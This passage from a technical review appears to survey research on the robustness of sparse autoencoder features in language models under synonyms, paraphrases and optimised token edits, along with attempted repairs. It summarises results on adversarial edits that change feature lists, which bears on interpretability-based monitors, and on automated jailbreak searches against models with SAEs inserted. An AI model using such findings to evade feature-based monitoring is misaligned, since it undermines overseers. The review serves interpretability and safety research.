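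If the differences between layers come from the language model, part of the effect within each layer may come from it too. We can't tell from the layer results how large that part is, because each layer has a separately trained SAE, so comparing layers changes both the model's representation and the SAE.

### Edits of unequal size

Research on brain signals shows how misleading it can be not to measure the size of an edit. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, trained SAEs on models that process electroencephalography (EEG) recordings. Researchers often name a feature after a concept because the feature responds when they remove that concept from the input. Cao and colleagues removed the alpha band, the part of the signal between 8 and 12 Hz, and compared the effect with that of removing an equally wide band between 30 and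 34 Hz. Averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing the alpha band had 7.33 times as large an effect on how often features were active.

Most of this apparent sensitivity to alpha waves came from the size of the edit. EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha distorted the recording about 3 to 8 times as much as removing the other band. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each recording until both caused the same distortion, the ratio fell to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations were still above 1.

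In Li and colleagues' single-token experiments, every edit counts as an edit distance of 1, but the tokens "hopefully" and "setImageBitmap" may well move the hidden state by very different amounts. A matched test would pair each token that the search found with an ordinary word that moves the hidden state equally far, and compare how many features each displaces. If the ordinary words displaced just as many, the feature changes would only reflect how far the hidden state moved. If the searched tokens displaced far more, the search would have found directions in which the SAE is overly sensitive.

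Cao and colleagues stress that nobody has yet measured how large this confound is in language models. Their results also depended on how they defined the size of an edit. When they divided the original responses by the spectral energy removed, instead of matching the distortion, the ratio fell to 0.28, and alpha appeared to have less effect than the control band. Anyone running a matched test on language models would have to make the same choice, because two edits that move h by the same distance can change its direction by different amounts.

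## How features hold up under ordinary rewording, and attempts to steady them

For someone who runs an SAE on ordinary text, what matters is how much the feature list changes when people phrase the same thing differently. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and averaged the results:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Overlap with the original |
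|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

A synonym therefore displaced about 30% of the list, compared with 70–80% for the optimised edits in the main experiment. That is still a lot for a change that most readers would barely notice. It's hard to say how much of it is a fault, because synonyms rarely match exactly and the test has no baseline. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a design that would provide one. It compares the active features of pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, such as wording, language or script. A 30% loss from a synonym would be more worrying if translating the whole sentence displaced about as much of the list.

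The synonyms never switched the individually selected features on or off, but the test covered only the five most active and the five least active features on each text, which were probably the hardest to switch. The result suggests that a synonym leaves a text's dominant features in place. The 30% loss must have come from features lower down the list, which this part of the test did not cover, so the result offers no assurance for a monitor that relies on one of them.

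### Testing a feature on new text like its own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied features one at a time. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. A feature's activating texts, the usual basis for its label, can't reveal the similar texts on which it is inactive. The test has three steps:

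1. Collect 15 snippets that activate the feature from 2 million tokens of ordinary text. Ten are the strongest examples, and the sampling of the other five favours strong activation.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts of the same kind.
3. Run ten new texts through the language model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction on which it is active.

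GPT-4.1-mini isn't given the feature's label. In early trials, including an automatically generated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving the label out also prevents a bad label from lowering a feature's score, but it means that a high score doesn't show that the label is right. If a feature labelled "fruit" is active only on texts about watermelons, the new texts will also be about watermelons, so the feature could score 1.0 even though it isn't active on texts about apples.

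The main experiment used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them and kept 2,061. They dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 snippets, and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their snippets after the snippets were cut to about 20 tokens. Most of the remaining features scored well on sensitivity. However, of the 1,347 that looked clear from their examples, with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) with 0.2 or less.

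The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Interpretability scores are also a weak guide to whether an SAE has been fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and still obtained scores of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, human annotators rated texts without knowing their source. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the misses were real. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, but three of them may have failed to activate because the new texts opened with the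 triggering words, which left the model no context before them.

The choice of features probably matters more. Across 112 smaller SAEs, dropping the features that failed on their own shortened snippets raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the dropped features may work well with longer context, and others may be unreliable. The averages therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, and a feature picked at random could well do worse.

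Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features averaged 0.92–0.94, while those with a million averaged 0.85–0.87, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. The decline also appeared in all seven types of SAE among the 112 smaller ones, and in Gemma Scope it remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active. Feature absorption probably contributes. An SAE with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra can keep fewer features active by using only the algebra feature on algebra texts, so the mathematics feature does not activate on them. Larger dictionaries have more room for such specialised features.

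Work on images has found a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped. They checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched in the right direction, and found that larger dictionaries could make the switching less reliable.

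### Which features a paraphrase removes

Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature that was active on a text was still active on a full paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, using different words and sentence structure, and people checked that the meaning was preserved. The team trained its own TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, which let them vary the dictionary width and the number of features kept, k, separately.

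The trouble was mostly with rare features, defined as those active on 0.5–5% of a large sample of hidden states. Averaged over three dictionary widths, their results were:

| Features kept, k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near-tie, the scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01. Width alone made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. Raising k from 32 to 128 cut the reconstruction error of the widest SAEs from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chooses k for good reconstruction may therefore get less stable rare features, and the usual training measures would not show this.

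This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with SAE width and rose with the number of active features. Differences between the SAEs may explain part of the conflict, but I suspect the choice of starting examples matters more.

Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest examples, and a looser cutoff makes it easier for similar texts to activate the feature. Huang and colleagues counted every feature active on a text, however weakly, and a larger k adds many weakly active features to that count.

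The reason weak cases matter is the same as in the earlier toy example of a cutoff. Write m for a feature's margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff, and η for the amount by which a paraphrase changes that margin. The feature drops out when m + η < 0, so

P(dropout) = P(η < −m)

If paraphrases shift all margins by about the same amount, the features with the smallest margins should drop out most often. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by margin. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff, 44.7% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the group furthest away. Overall, about half the features dropped out.

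The pattern also held in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma2-9B, where the dropout rate fell from 61.8% for features nearest the threshold to 1.5% for those furthest from it. The overall rate was about a quarter. In the four groups nearest the threshold, paraphrasing lowered the average margin by about 0.4, which is enough to switch off a feature that clears its threshold by 0.1 but not one that clears it by 16. These margins probably also explain why synonyms never switched off the most active features in Li and colleagues' test.

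Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may rightly track wording or grammar, so a feature that switches off after a paraphrase is not always a mistake. One of their paraphrases turns "Former secretary of state Hillary Clinton" into "Hillary Clinton, the ex-secretary of state". A feature for the word "former" should switch off here, while a feature for politicians should stay on. The sensitivity score counts a loss of either feature as a failure, and Huang and colleagues leave open how many of the lost features stood for concepts that the paraphrase had kept.

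A feature can also stay active while its effect on the model's answer changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested this on sentences the model had to complete with the right person's name. It changed the places and objects in the sentences and measured the effect of removing single features. The effects persisted on average, but they grew for some features and weakened for others.

### Training features to keep their rank

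Huang and colleagues used the margin result to design a repair. During training, they gave the SAE pairs of originals and paraphrases and added a second term to the loss:

L_rank = λ · average over i of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

The index i runs over the features active on the original text, and a_i(x′) is feature i's score on the paraphrase. B(x′) is a smooth average of the scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, which belong to the features most likely to replace feature i. The term is zero when a_i(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least γ, and grows as that lead shrinks below γ. The weight λ sets how much the term counts relative to reconstruction.

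On texts not used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff worked much worse, roughly quadrupling the reconstruction error and making rare features less stable.

The repair has clear limits. Rare features still dropped out of about 45% of paraphrases. The gain was only 1.7 points on a Qwen model, and on Gemma2-9B sensitivity fell by 0.8 points. A further check raises a more basic doubt. Huang and colleagues also measured how often rare features that were active on one text were active on a paraphrase of an *unrelated* text:

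| | Paraphrase of the same text | Paraphrase of an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 69.0% | 45.2% |
| After the repair | 75.5% | 50.7% |

Both rates rose by similar amounts, so the features became only slightly better at distinguishing the right paraphrase from the wrong one. Much of the added stability may come from features that are now active on more texts of any kind, and a feature that is active regardless of meaning is no more useful than a dead one. However, Huang and colleagues report that few rare features became common.

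The direction of the effects is more dependable than any single sensitivity figure. The same unrepaired SAEs scored 0.585 on the texts used to choose settings and 0.467 on the held-out texts, and an appendix gives 0.454 for what appears to be the same configuration.

Huang and colleagues tested the repair only on paraphrases, not on optimised edits. Keeping a feature's score just above those of the closest competing features may help when the score shifts slightly, but it would probably do little against a search for the word that shifts the score most.

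### Masked training and SAEs as a defence

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training text instead of the loss. They replaced 30% of tokens at random with "..." before passing the text to the language model. Words that usually occur together then do so less often, which should make the SAE less likely to absorb a general feature into a specific one. Absorption fell in the sparsest SAEs. Classifiers built on the features also improved on unfamiliar kinds of data, by 1.48 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma2-2B, though they remained worse than classifiers built directly on hidden states.

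Some of the other reported gains are on two benchmark measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either, partly because scores on both can get worse as an SAE trains longer. Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test paraphrases or optimised edits, so the "robustness" in their title mainly means robustness to a change of dataset.

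Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used optimised edits, but to study a different property. They put an SAE inside the language model, so that later layers received the reconstruction ĥ in place of the hidden state h. They then ran two automated jailbreak methods, which search for text to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. The median success rate across six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one method and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other, even though both searches ran against the model with the SAE in place.

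Sparser SAEs generally gave more protection. Saiyed and colleagues suggest the SAE acts as a bottleneck, which makes it harder for a search to find text that works. The protection had a drawback in some layers. With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma2-9B, 12.2% of harmful requests succeeded with no added text.

These results don't conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. Saiyed and colleagues measured whether the model produced harmful output, not whether the features kept their meaning. An SAE could block most jailbreaks even if an edit replaced much of its feature list. So none of the three methods has yet passed Li and colleagues' test, in which a search tries to change the features themselves.

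### Transcoders, crosscoders and neurons

Transcoders and crosscoders, which are closely related to SAEs, may share the problem. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict a later activation from an earlier one, and a crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. Li and colleagues left tests of both to future work. Tian and colleagues also list transcoders and individual neurons as next steps for their sensitivity test.

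No equivalent test seems to have appeared for transcoders, crosscoders or neurons. Neurons would be especially useful to test because they are part of the language model itself. If a synonym or a token found by search changed the list of most active neurons as much as it changed the list of SAE features, a separately trained dictionary could not be the cause. If the neurons stayed much steadier on the same texts, there would be a stronger case that the SAE causes the instability.
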